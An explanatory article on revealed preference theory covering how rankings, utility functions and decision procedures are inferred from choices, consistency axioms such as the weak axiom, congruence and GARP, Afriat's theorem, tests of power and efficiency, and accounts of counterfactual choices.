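# Inferring preferences and decision procedures from what an agent would choose

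## What does it mean to infer preferences from choices?

To infer preferences from choices is to look for a ranking of the options, or a fuller account of the agent's goals and beliefs, that would produce the choices on record. The agent is usually a person, but it may be a firm, an animal or a machine. Most of the mathematics comes from microeconomics. Philosophers, who contribute much of the argument, disagree about whether these preferences are states of the agent's mind or only a compact description of what the agent does.

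### Three jobs

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) introduces choice with the example of a worker applying for jobs. In spring she has offers for jobs *a* and *b*, and takes *a*. A year later she has offers for *b* and *c*, and takes *b*. An observer concludes that she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. The observer also infers that she prefers *a* to *c* and would take *a* if she had offers for all three, although nobody has seen her make either of those choices.

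A *menu* is the set of options an agent chooses from on one occasion, so the worker has faced the menus {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*}. A *choice function* specifies which option or options the agent would choose from each menu. An option *x* is *revealed preferred* to *y* if the agent chooses *x* from a menu that also contains *y*. A *preference ranking* orders the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. It is complete, meaning that it covers every pair, and transitive, meaning that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. A *utility function* represents the agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to better options. To *rationalise* a set of choices is to find a ranking or utility function that would produce them if the agent maximised it.

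With three jobs, four menus offer more than one job (the three pairs and the full set). If the worker always settles on one job, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that only six of the 24 fit a ranking. The worker's two known choices are compatible with six choice functions, and only one of these fits a ranking, with *a* first, *b* second and *c* last. So the observations cut the possibilities by a factor of four, from 24 to six, and the assumption that she has a ranking cuts them by a factor of six, from six to one.

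*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) lists three assumptions that economists normally make when they infer preferences from choices: the agent sees the options as they are, the agent's choices maximise some ranking, and that ranking is the one the agent has in mind. The first assumption fails in one of the paper's examples. A man receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order, and picks A. An observer thinks he prefers A, but he never looked inside the files. He saw his options as the top and bottom of the pile, and he likes the top better.

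In another of their cases, a more troubling one, a man has a clear idea of what would make him happy but, through some fault in how he operates, always picks whatever would make him least happy. His choices are consistent and a ranking rationalises them, but that ranking is the reverse of his own. An observer could not discover this by checking his choices for consistency.

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* add the condition that the ranking must not change with the menu. If the worker learns something about job *a* from also being offered job *c*, we can't infer her choice from the smaller menu by looking at her choice from the larger one.

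### The choices nobody sees

In the MIT notes, a choice function describes what someone "would have chosen under various hypothetical constraints". Almost all of a choice function is hypothetical. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more (2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, minus the empty set and the ten subsets with a single member), and twenty options form more than a million. A person with ten job offers chooses once, or perhaps twice if the first job falls through. The rest of her choice function consists of *counterfactual conditionals*, statements of what would happen if something false were true, such as "if only *b* and *c* had made offers, she would have taken *b*".

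If the worker has one fixed strict ranking of the ten jobs, nine choices are enough to find it. She chooses from all ten, then from the nine that remain after her first pick is removed, and so on until the order is complete. Osborne and Rubinstein use this construction in a proof. The resulting order determines what she would choose from each of the other 1,004 menus, so nobody has to offer them. If she has no such ranking, the nine choices still produce an order, and nothing in those choices would show that it is wrong about the other menus.

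Applied economists take the same approach with more elaborate methods. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) quotes a description of their procedure by the economists Bernheim and Rangel. The analyst picks a family of utility functions with adjustable parameters, estimates the parameters from the menus that have data, and then uses the estimated function to predict choices from all the other menus. Often these predictions are the main goal, since an economist may want to know what people would buy at prices that no shop has yet charged.

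Nobody can rerun the worker's spring with a different set of offers. An observer can only compare choices she made on different dates, and has to assume that her ranking didn't change in between. What a counterfactual about her choices means, and what could count as evidence for it, are questions about causation. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, which is based on interventions, is one way to answer them.

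### What Samuelson wanted

The idea of inferring preferences from choices began as an attempt to do without preferences. In the history given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure. On that view, someone prefers *x* to *y* because *x* gives them more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, and argued that social scientists should keep to comparisons of better and worse. John Hicks and Roy Allen took this further in 1934, but they still treated preferences as evaluations in people's heads.

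In 1938 Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, applied the same criticism to the economists who had made it. They had stopped claiming to know by introspection how utility behaves, but they still made claims about the rates at which a consumer would swap one good for another and feel no worse off. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, Samuelson asked why anyone should accept these claims, since the rates were just as hidden. He proposed to "start anew", dropping "the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

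He replaced them with a theory of demand that mentions only prices, income and quantities, all of which an outsider can record. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, describes its two parts. The first is a set of demand functions, which give the amount of each good a consumer buys at given prices and a given income. The second is a consistency condition: if she buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, then she buys the other only when she cannot afford the first.

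Beck notes the irony that Samuelson's project, which aimed to get rid of utility, ended up supplying the tools for deriving it. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger consistency condition than Samuelson's implies everything about demand that ordinal utility theory does. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

Samuelson may not have minded much. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) concludes from Samuelson's early papers and dissertation that he was already an advocate of ordinal utility by about mid-1938. According to Moscati, the usual picture of Samuelson as a young behaviourist trying to rid economics of the mind is misleading.

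### Three claims under one name

Partly because of this history, "revealed preference" now refers to at least three things, which Beck distinguishes, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

The research programme consists of theorems and methods for inferring a utility function from choice data and using it to make predictions. One can use them without holding any view about minds.

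Another thesis, about evidence, is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. This rules out using brain scans or asking people what they like. Behavioural economists and neuroeconomists reject the thesis in practice, since much of their work uses evidence from psychology and neuroscience.

*Behaviourism about preference* is the thesis that when an economist ascribes to someone a preference for *x* over *y*, the economist means only that the person would choose *x* in certain circumstances in which *y* is available. Its rival, *mentalism about preference*, holds that a preference is an inner state that helps to cause the choice. The behaviourist thesis covers only the economist's technical use of the word, so, as Beck remarks, an economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her own mind. Vredenburgh,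 who defends a version of behaviourism, finds the name "revealed preference" unfortunate because it suggests that choices are evidence for a hidden psychological state, when the theorists in question mean no such state.

Even if choices were the only evidence about preferences, preferences could still be something other than choices, as Dietrich and List (2016) explain in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. An archaeologist's evidence, for example, consists of pots, pans and other broken objects, but her theories are about how people lived. The reverse inference, from what preferences are to what counts as evidence about them, is more defensible. If preferences were nothing but patterns of choice, it would make some sense to study them through choices alone, and Beck observes that people often use the behaviourist thesis to justify doing so.

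The observer of the job applicant doesn't need either thesis, because the inference from two choices to a third is equally sound or unsound whether the applicant's ranking is a state of her mind or a summary of her behaviour.

### A ranking, a utility function with credences, a procedure

Observers also differ in how much they try to recover, and the more they want, the more they have to assume.

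The least ambitious target is a ranking. When a utility function represents only a ranking, its numbers are meaningful only for their order, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same agent. Averaging them is therefore meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two even-odds gambles, one between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, the other between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Relabelling the best outcome 10 instead of 5 leaves the order unchanged but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble looks better.

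Inferring even a simple preference ranking from choices requires an assumption about what the agent believes. Beck repeats the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that she prefers wasabi will predict her later choices badly. The inferred ranking is right only if the agent knows what the options are, or if the observer describes them as she understands them.

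A more demanding goal is to infer a utility function that also measures how much better one outcome is than another, along with the agent's *credences*, her degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The method for measuring these differences goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The encyclopedia illustrates it with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Another traveller with the same ranking might be indifferent at 1/10, because for her Bangkok is hardly better than Amsterdam. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.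 If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be 4 for the first traveller.

This calculation assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of its prizes weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that she believes the chances she is told. Outside lotteries there is usually nobody to tell her, and the weights have to be her own credences. For an act *A*, with *P*(*s*) her credence that the world is in state *s*, and *A*(*s*) the outcome of the act in that state, the formula is

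$$EU(A) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(A(s)).$$

In an example from Dietrich and List, Franz leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and the office has none. Suppose the utilities are −1 for the walk, *v* for the coffee and 0 for staying put, and his credence that he will get coffee is *p*. He goes if *pv* is greater than 1, and an observer who sees him go learns only that. He may be nearly certain of getting coffee and want it mildly (*p* = 0.9, *v* = 2), or doubt he will get it and want it badly (*p* = 0.3, *v* = 4). Distinguishing these cases requires observing more choices and making further assumptions about how beliefs and wants combine.

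The hardest thing to infer is the agent's *decision procedure*, the rule or process that takes the agent from information, beliefs and goals to a choice. Even a complete choice function may not be enough. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first one who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. Economists call this *satisficing*. Suppose she rates Adams at −1, Brown at −2, Clark at 1 and Davis at 3, and "good enough" means 0 or more. Faced with Clark and Davis, she hires Clark, because she stops before she gets to Davis. Faced with Adams and Brown, she hires Brown, because neither is good enough and Brown is last. The ranking Clark, Davis, Brown, Adams correctly predicts her choice from every menu, but her own ratings put Davis above Clark and Adams above Brown. Someone who took the ranking as a description of how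 she decides would also wrongly conclude that she compares candidates with one another.

If she interviews in reverse alphabetical order, the ranking that fits her choices becomes Davis, Clark, Adams, Brown, which is her true opinion. Her ratings and procedure have not changed. To notice this, an observer would need to record the order of the interviews as well as the menus and the hires. Rubinstein and Salant see no reason to discard such information when it is available.

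They also show that an observer can sometimes recover a procedure from choices alone, provided the observer already knows what kind of procedure to look for. Their example is a traveller who first strikes out any hotel that another on the menu beats on both stars and price, then applies some more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose she takes *c* from {*a*, *c*} but *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}. No single ranking fits both choices, since it would have to put *c* above *a* and *a* above *c*, so an observer who assumed that she always takes the highest-ranked option would conclude only that she was inconsistent. Someone who assumes the two-stage procedure can infer that *b* beats *c* on both stars and price, because adding *b* made her give up *c* even though she did not choose *b*.

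## When do choices from many menus determine a ranking?

The traveller who takes hotel *c* from {*a*, *c*} but hotel *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*} cannot be choosing by a single ranking. Economists can detect every such failure by testing a condition on the choices, and the right condition depends on which menus the agent has faced. Comparing menus two at a time is enough if the choices cover all finite menus, but some menus are nearly always missing, and then an observer also has to follow chains of choices from one menu to the next.

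### Alpha, beta and the weak axiom

Let *C*(*A*) be the set of options the agent would choose from menu *A*. It always contains at least one option, and it contains several if the agent would accept any of them. Such ties are hard to observe. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines eating a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday at the same cafeteria. He leaves open whether an observer has seen him choose all three from one menu or make a single choice of a three-day plan.

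The economist Amartya Sen stated two conditions that compare a menu *A* with a larger menu *B* containing everything in *A*.

- *Property alpha*: if *x* is in *C*(*B*) and *x* is also on menu *A*, then *x* is in *C*(*A*).
- *Property beta*: if *x* and *y* are both in *C*(*A*), and *y* is in *C*(*B*), then *x* is in *C*(*B*).

Alpha requires that a chosen option stay chosen when other options are removed. The hotel traveller's choices violate it. Border traces alpha to John Nash, who used it in his theory of bargaining under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and to Herman Chernoff, who used it to judge statistical procedures. Beta requires that if two options are both chosen from a small menu, either both or neither are chosen from any larger menu that contains it.

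*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) gives one example that violates only alpha and another that violates only beta. In the first, a shopper's choices from pairs of fruit rank apples first, bananas and kiwis level, and dates last. Offered all four, the shopper would accept apples or dates. This violates alpha because the shopper rejects dates when the only alternative is apples. In the second, a holidaymaker picks Amsterdam over Brussels but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of the cities. Offered all three, the holidaymaker would accept Amsterdam or Korea. This violates beta because Brussels and Korea are both acceptable as a pair, but only Korea remains acceptable when Amsterdam is added.

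The holidaymaker follows a rule of rejecting any option that loses a head-to-head comparison. No ranking fits these choices, because Korea would have to tie with both cities while one city ranked above the other. Ties may fail to be transitive for ordinary reasons. Border can't tell *n* micrograms of sugar in his coffee from *n* + 1, for any *n*, but he can tell one microgram from ten million.

The *weak axiom of revealed preference* applies to menus that overlap, even if neither contains the other. It requires that if the agent chooses *x* from some menu that contains *y*, then whenever it chooses *y* from a menu that contains *x*, it must choose *x* too. Border distinguishes four ways to read Samuelson's original condition when ties are possible, and this is the usual one.

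If the agent's choices cover every finite menu, three statements are equivalent: the choices satisfy alpha and beta, they satisfy the weak axiom, and there is a complete and transitive ranking such that *C*(*A*) is the set of top-ranked options in every menu *A*. In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (2009), Bossert and Suzumura credit the classical results of this kind to Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Sen (1971).

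1. *A ranking implies alpha and beta.* The best option on a large menu is still the best on any smaller menu that includes it. If *x* and *y* tie for best on *A*, and *y* is best on *B*, then *x* is level with *y* and so is also best on *B*.
2. *Alpha and beta imply the weak axiom.* Suppose the agent chooses *x* from a menu containing *y*, and *y* from a menu *B* containing *x*. By alpha, the agent would accept either from the pair {*x*, *y*}. By beta, *x* must then be in *C*(*B*) along with *y*.
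3. *The weak axiom implies a ranking.* Call *x* at least as good as *y* if *x* is in *C*({*x*, *y*}). This covers every pair, because the agent always chooses something. For transitivity, suppose *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, and consider {*x*, *y*, *z*}. If the agent chooses *z* there, the weak axiom brings in *y*, and if the agent chooses *y*, it brings in *x*. So the agent chooses *x* in every case. The weak axiom then rules out choosing *z* alone from {*x*, *z*}, which makes *x* at least as good as *z*.

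This ranking also reproduces the choice from every menu *A*. If *x* is in *C*(*A*), then by the weak axiom the agent never chooses another member of *A* over *x* in a pair, so *x* is at least as good as everything in *A*. Conversely, suppose *x* in *A* is at least as good as everything in *A*, and let *y* be any option the agent chooses from *A*. Then *x* is in *C*({*x*, *y*}), so by the weak axiom *x* is also in *C*(*A*).

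The argument uses only *A* itself and menus with two or three options, so, as Border notes, the theorem needs only the pairs and triples. *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem* (He 2012) shows that larger menus can replace them. A family of menus is enough if the agent chooses each option from at least one menu in the family and also faces every union of up to three of these menus. A shopper might face a union of two budgets when a shop offers a discount for buying in bulk.

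A ranking of this kind can be strange. Border describes someone with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. This person takes the $2 when offered all three sums, and their choices satisfy every condition above.

### Three options and a missing menu

The worker with three possible jobs has 24 possible choice functions if she always settles on one job. Each of the three pairs can go either way, which gives eight patterns of choice over pairs, and each pattern allows three choices from the full menu. Six of the eight patterns follow a ranking, and the other two are cycles, such as *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. Six choice functions therefore fit a ranking, because each of the six ranked patterns fits only if she also chooses the top-ranked job from the full menu. Of the other 18, 12 fail because she chooses a lower-ranked job from the full menu,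 and six fail because her choices over pairs form a cycle.

| Choices from the pairs | Choice from all three | Number of choice functions | Fits a ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a ranking | The top of that ranking | 6 | Yes |
| Follow a ranking | Some other option | 12 | No |
| Form a cycle | Any option | 6 | No |

When ties are allowed, an even smaller share of choice functions fit a ranking. Each pair then has three possible outcomes and the full menu of three options has seven, so there are 189 possible choice functions, and 13 of them fit a ranking.

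Border uses the cycle to show what can go wrong when menus are missing. Suppose an observer has seen the worker choose from each of the three pairs but never from all three jobs. The weak axiom applies only to menus that share at least two options, and any two of these pairs share only one. Her choices therefore satisfy the axiom, although no ranking fits them. The observer can tell that she will break the axiom if she is offered all three jobs, whichever one she takes. If she takes *a*, she passes over *c*, which she chose over *a*. If she takes *b*, she passes over *a*, which she chose over *b*. If she takes *c*, she passes over *b*, which she chose over *c*.

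Cycles can also cost an agent money. Bossert and Suzumura repeat Howard Raiffa's story of Mr Jones, who prefers property A to B, B to C, and C to A. Jones owns A and pays an estate agent a small premium to swap it for C, then another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back.

Economists have disagreed about whether to assume that the weak axiom holds on pairs and triples that nobody has observed. Arrow thought the theory of demand would be much simpler if it covered all finite menus. Sen argued that even a theory restricted to shopping budgets has to assume the axiom for infinitely many unobserved budgets, so there was no good reason to exclude other menus. Border contrasts this with the approach of Hal Varian, who wanted to test whether shoppers maximise anything at all. Theorems that require choices from every pair and triple are no use for such a test, because shops don't offer those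 menus. Sen's argument seems right for an analyst who has already decided to treat the shopper as having a ranking, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether she has one.

### Chains of choices

When menus are missing, we can look for contradictions across several choices at once. Say that a chain leads from *x* to *y* if the agent chose *x* when some *u* was available, chose *u* when some *v* was available, and so on down to *y*. In 1966 the economist Marcel Richter proposed the congruence axiom: if a chain leads from *x* to *y*, and the agent chooses *y* from a menu containing *x*, then *x* must also be among the choices from that menu. We can tell that the worker's cycle violates this axiom without knowing her choice from the full menu, because a chain leads from *a* through *b* to *c*, but she chooses only *c* from {*a*, *c*}.

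Richter's theorem holds for any set of options and any collection of menus. An agent's choices satisfy the congruence axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking reproduces them exactly. If such a ranking exists, the axiom holds because moving down a ranking, or along its ties, never leads to an option above the starting point. For the other direction, Border sketches a proof that begins with the relation formed by the chains. This relation is transitive, but it usually leaves some pairs unranked. By a theorem Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930, those pairs can be ranked without reversing any strict preference.

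There are usually several ways to fill the gaps in a ranking. A worker who takes *a* from {*a*, *b*} and *b* from {*b*, *c*} leaves no gap, and her ranking must be *a*, *b*, *c*. If she takes *a* from both {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, three rankings fit, because *b* may be above, below or level with *c*. Consistent choices guarantee that some ranking fits them, but they determine the whole ranking only if chains of choices link every pair of options.

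Houthakker's *strong axiom* (1950) is an earlier condition on chains. If a chain leads from *x* to *y*, and at each link the agent rejected the next option, then the agent must never choose *y* when *x* is available. For agents who always choose exactly one option, this is equivalent to Richter's condition. Bossert and Suzumura report that Richter's condition is more demanding when ties are allowed and the collection of menus is arbitrary.

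### Budgets

For a shopper, the menu is the set of all bundles she can afford. The cost of bundle *x* at prices *p* is *p* · *x*. For example, at prices (2, 1), a bundle of three units of the first good and one of the second costs 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

Suppose a consumer buys (3, 1) at prices (2, 1), and later buys (1, 3) at prices (1, 2). On the first occasion she spends 7, when (1, 3) would have cost 5. On the second she again spends 7, when (3, 1) would have cost 5. Each time she could have afforded the bundle she rejected, so the two purchases violate the weak axiom. She buys more of whichever good is more expensive, and could have bought the same two bundles for 10 instead of 14 by buying each one on the other occasion.

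With more than two goods, an observer also has to check the chains. Imagine someone who spends £2 a day on one piece of fruit:

| Day | Apple | Banana | Mango | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | Apple |
| 2 | £3 | £2 | £1 | Banana |
| 3 | £1 | £3 | £2 | Mango |

A shopper buys an apple on the first day, when a banana is also affordable but a mango is not. On the second day she buys a banana when a mango is also affordable but an apple is not, and on the third day she buys a mango when an apple is also affordable but a banana is not. No two of these choices contradict each other, but together they put apple above banana, banana above mango and mango above apple. Bossert and Suzumura note that Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that choices without pairwise contradictions cannot form such a cycle when there are only two goods, and that David Gale showed in 1960 that they can when there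 are more.

Most applied work uses the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. At observation *t* the shopper faces prices *p*ᵗ and buys *x*ᵗ. If another bundle would have cost no more, then *x*ᵗ is at least as good. If the other bundle would have cost strictly less, then *x*ᵗ is better, since she could have bought that bundle and had money left for something else she wanted. GARP requires that if a chain of "at least as good" comparisons ranks one bundle at least as high as another, the second is not strictly better than the first by this test. The strong axiom also excludes cycles in which every comparison is an exact tie in cost. GARP allows these cycles, so a shopper can be indifferent between two bundles and buy each in turn.

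The inference from "cheaper" to "worse" assumes that she always wants more of something. Without such an assumption, any purchases would be consistent with some ranking because, as Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) point out in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a person who is indifferent between all options could choose anything. Richter's theorem instead avoids this problem by requiring the agent to choose all of the best options and nothing else.

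Afriat's theorem of 1967 shows that GARP is the only restriction that utility maximisation places on a finite list of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it as an equivalence between GARP, the existence of a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function that rationalises the purchases, and the existence of numbers *u*ᵗ and positive numbers *λ*ᵗ such that, for every pair of observations *s* and *t*,

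$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t).$$

Here *u*ᵗ is the utility of the bundle she bought at observation *t*, and *λ*ᵗ is roughly what one more unit of money would have been worth to her then. Under the inequality, if bundle *s* would have cost more than bundle *t* at *t*'s prices, it can be better by at most what the extra money was worth to her. If it would have cost less, it must be worse by at least the value of the saving.

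With such numbers in hand, the utility function is easy to write down:

$$U(x)=\min_t\left\{u^t+\lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\right\}.$$

The inequalities guarantee that *U*(*x*ᵗ) = *u*ᵗ. For any other bundle *y* that was affordable at observation *t*, the cost difference *p*ᵗ · (*y* − *x*ᵗ) is zero or negative, so *U*(*y*) is at most *u*ᵗ, and she could not have done better. Deriving the numbers *u* and *λ* from GARP is harder. Dziewulski and colleagues begin with the bundles that no chain places below another, and work downwards. At each level they make *u* low enough and *λ* high enough to satisfy the inequalities involving the bundles above.

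No such numbers exist for the shopper who bought (3, 1) and then (1, 3). Her purchases require *u*² ≤ *u*¹ − 2*λ*¹ and *u*¹ ≤ *u*² − 2*λ*². Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ*¹ + *λ*²), which is impossible when both *λ*s are positive.

Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe two routine ways to check real data. One lists the direct comparisons, adds the chains with a standard algorithm, and looks for a chain that some purchase contradicts. The other searches for the *u*s and *λ*s by linear programming. They also note that the theorem makes concavity untestable. A concave utility function gives a mixture of two bundles at least the corresponding mixture of their utilities. If a shopper's purchases fit any utility function on which she always wants more, they also fit a concave one.

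### How unique is the utility function?

Swap the shopper's two bundles, so that she buys (1, 3) at prices (2, 1) and (3, 1) at prices (1, 2). She spends 5 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 7, so GARP holds. Setting both *u*s to 0 and both *λ*s to 1 satisfies Afriat's inequalities and gives

$$U(x,y)=\min\{2x+y-5,\; x+2y-5\},$$

according to which the two bundles are equally good. But *u*¹ = 1 and *u*² = 0 would also do, and the function that results puts (1, 3) above (3, 1). Her purchases are perfectly consistent and do not even show which of the two bundles she prefers.

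Her earlier choices do limit what she can buy next if she satisfies GARP. Suppose that prices become (1, 1) and she spends her whole budget of 4. If she bought less than one unit of the first good, her new bundle would have been strictly cheaper than (1, 3) at the prices where she chose (1, 3). Buying it now, when she can also afford (1, 3), would contradict that earlier choice. By the same reasoning with (3, 1), she can't buy more than three units of the first good. She must therefore buy between one and three units, a range that covers half of the budget line. Crawford and De Rock describe such forecasts and bounds on preferences, and note that the bounds can be very wide with few observations but tighten as more come in.

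Even a complete ranking doesn't determine a unique utility function. If *u* represents a ranking, so does any strictly increasing transformation of *u*, such as its cube, and every other utility function for the ranking is a transformation of this kind. When there are infinitely many options, there may be no utility function. Border's example is an agent who compares bundles by the amount of the first good and looks at the second only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, but a utility function for it would need a separate interval of numbers for each possible amount of the first good, and the number line can't contain that many non-overlapping intervals. From any budget, this agent spends everything on the first good, as would someone who cares only about that good.

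Choices between lotteries narrow the possibilities much further. Suppose an agent's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, and satisfies two more axioms. *Continuity* requires that if lottery *p* is better than *q*, and *q* is better than *r*, then some gamble between *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*. *Independence* requires that if *p* is better than *q*, then a gamble that gives *p* with some probability and *r* otherwise is better than the same gamble with *q* in place of *p*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. If *u* and *v* are utility functions whose expected values give this ranking, then *v* = *ku* + *m*, with *k* positive.

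Only the zero and unit of the utility scale can be chosen freely, as with the traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble on Cardiff or Amsterdam. This holds only because each lottery's utility must be the expected utility of its prizes. Cubing the expected utility of every lottery would leave their order unchanged, but the results would no longer be averages of the prizes' utilities.

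*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that estimates from finite data may fail to approach the true utility function as the data grow, even when the function is theoretically unique in this sense. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, the true function is *u* and the *k*th estimate is 1 + *u*/*k*. Every estimate represents the agent's preferences correctly, but as *k* grows the estimates approach the constant 1, which represents an agent who is indifferent between all options. Fixing the zero and unit in advance would solve the problem in this case. The paper's main result is that, for most standard theories of choice under uncertainty, data that recover the preferences also recover the utility function if the prizes are sums of money and the agent always prefers an option that pays more in every state of the world.

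### Near misses and easy passes

GARP is a yes-or-no test, and a shopper fails it whether she wastes a penny or half her income. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly a set of purchases fails, which economists call the *critical cost efficiency index*. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, *x*ᵗ counts as at least as good as another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than *e* times what she spent. Lowering *e* first discards comparisons with bundles that would have cost nearly as much as she spent. The index is the highest *e* at which no violation remains.

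The shopper who bought (3, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (1, 3) at prices (1, 2) spent 7 each time, and the bundle she rejected cost 5. If 7*e* is greater than 5, each bundle is revealed strictly preferred to the other, which violates GARP. At *e* = 5/7 the strict comparisons become exact ties, which GARP permits. Her index is therefore 5/7, or about 0.71, so an observer must allow for her wasting up to 29 per cent of her money to see her as maximising a utility function. The index would still be 5/7 if this pair of purchases appeared in a long and otherwise faultless record.

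Passing the test, on the other hand, may mean little, because someone choosing at random might also pass. The *power* of a test is the probability that a random chooser would fail it. With three options and every menu on offer, a random chooser who picks exactly one option from each menu has a 6 in 24 chance of fitting a ranking. The chance drops to 1 in 864 with four options and to about 1 in 2.6 billion with five. If only the three pairs are on offer, the weak axiom has no power, while Richter's condition has a power of one in four.

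With budgets, the test's power depends on how much they cross. Suppose a shopper has 7 to spend at prices (2, 1) and again at prices (1, 2), and picks a random point on each budget line. She breaks GARP only if both points fall in the third of the line that lies inside the other budget, which happens one time in nine. A random chooser would therefore pass 89 per cent of the time, so two consistent purchases are very weak evidence that she is maximising anything. Lowering the required index to 0.9 raises the pass rate to 93 per cent. If her income rises while prices stay the same, the budgets do not cross and she cannot fail. Twenty-five separate pairs of budgets that cross like the first two would make a much better test, because a random chooser would pass at most 5.3 per cent of the time, and comparing purchases from different pairs could only lower that figure.

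Laboratory experiments can offer people many crossing budgets. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, reanalysed three experiments in which people repeatedly divided a budget between two assets, each of which paid out in only one of two possible states. The subjects knew the probabilities of the two states, which were equal in most cases. Hardly anyone satisfied GARP exactly, so almost no one strictly maximised utility, but most people did so approximately. In the two experiments that used mainly undergraduates, more than 80 per cent had an index of at least 0.9, and in the third, which used a large representative sample, almost 60 per cent did.

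About half of the people who passed GARP at a reasonable threshold also made choices that fitted expected utility, with a similar allowance for error. A significant minority failed GARP or a further test, which people fail if they choose a gamble when a plainly better one is available. Suppose the two states are the sides of a fair coin, and someone pays 7 for a gamble that returns 3 on heads and 1 on tails, when a gamble that returns 1 on heads and 3 on tails costs 5. On its own, this purchase satisfies GARP, since a utility function that favours money on heads would explain it. Expected utility and the two main rival theories that Polisson and colleagues tested all rule it out.

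The 0.9 cut-off is a convention and does not follow from any theorem. An index below 1 could mean, for example, that the subject made an arithmetic mistake, overlooked an option, or changed tastes between rounds.

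## What does a claim about a choice never made assert?

A worker has offers of jobs *a*, *b* and *c*, and takes *a*. If her choice function assigns *b* to the menu {*b*, *c*}, that entry means she would have taken *b* if she had had no offer of *a*. She never faced that menu, so the entry can't record something she did. Philosophers have two main accounts of what would make the entry true. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis ask what she does in the possible situations without an offer of *a* that are most like the actual one. Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl ask what would happen if something took *a* off the menu and disturbed nothing else.

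### The nearest worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) states the first account with a selection function *f*, which takes a world *w* and a proposition *p* and returns the worlds most similar to *w* in which *p* is true. "If *p* were the case, *q* would be the case" is true at *w* if *q* is true in all those worlds.

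Adding detail to the "if" clause can therefore reverse the answer. If the worker had not been offered *a*, she would have taken *b*, but if she had not been offered *a* and *b*'s salary had been cut in half, she might have taken *c*, because the second claim is about different possible worlds.

Stalnaker allows at most one nearest world, while Lewis allows several. Suppose the worker is indifferent between *b* and *c*. If there is a single nearest world, she takes either *b* or *c* in that world, so either "she would have taken *b*" or "she would have taken *c*" is true. On Lewis's version, she may take *b* in some of the nearest worlds and *c* in others. Both claims are then false, and we can say only that she might have taken either. A choice function that lists every acceptable option fits Lewis's version better.

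Lewis also ranked the ways worlds can be similar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, his first priority is to avoid widespread breaches of the laws of nature. His second is to keep particular facts the same over as much of space and time as possible, and his third is to avoid small, local breaches. The nearest world in which the worker has no offer of *a* therefore shares our history until just before the offer goes out, when a "small miracle", such as a manager's finger missing a key, stops it. The worker already has her actual tastes by then, so they stay fixed.

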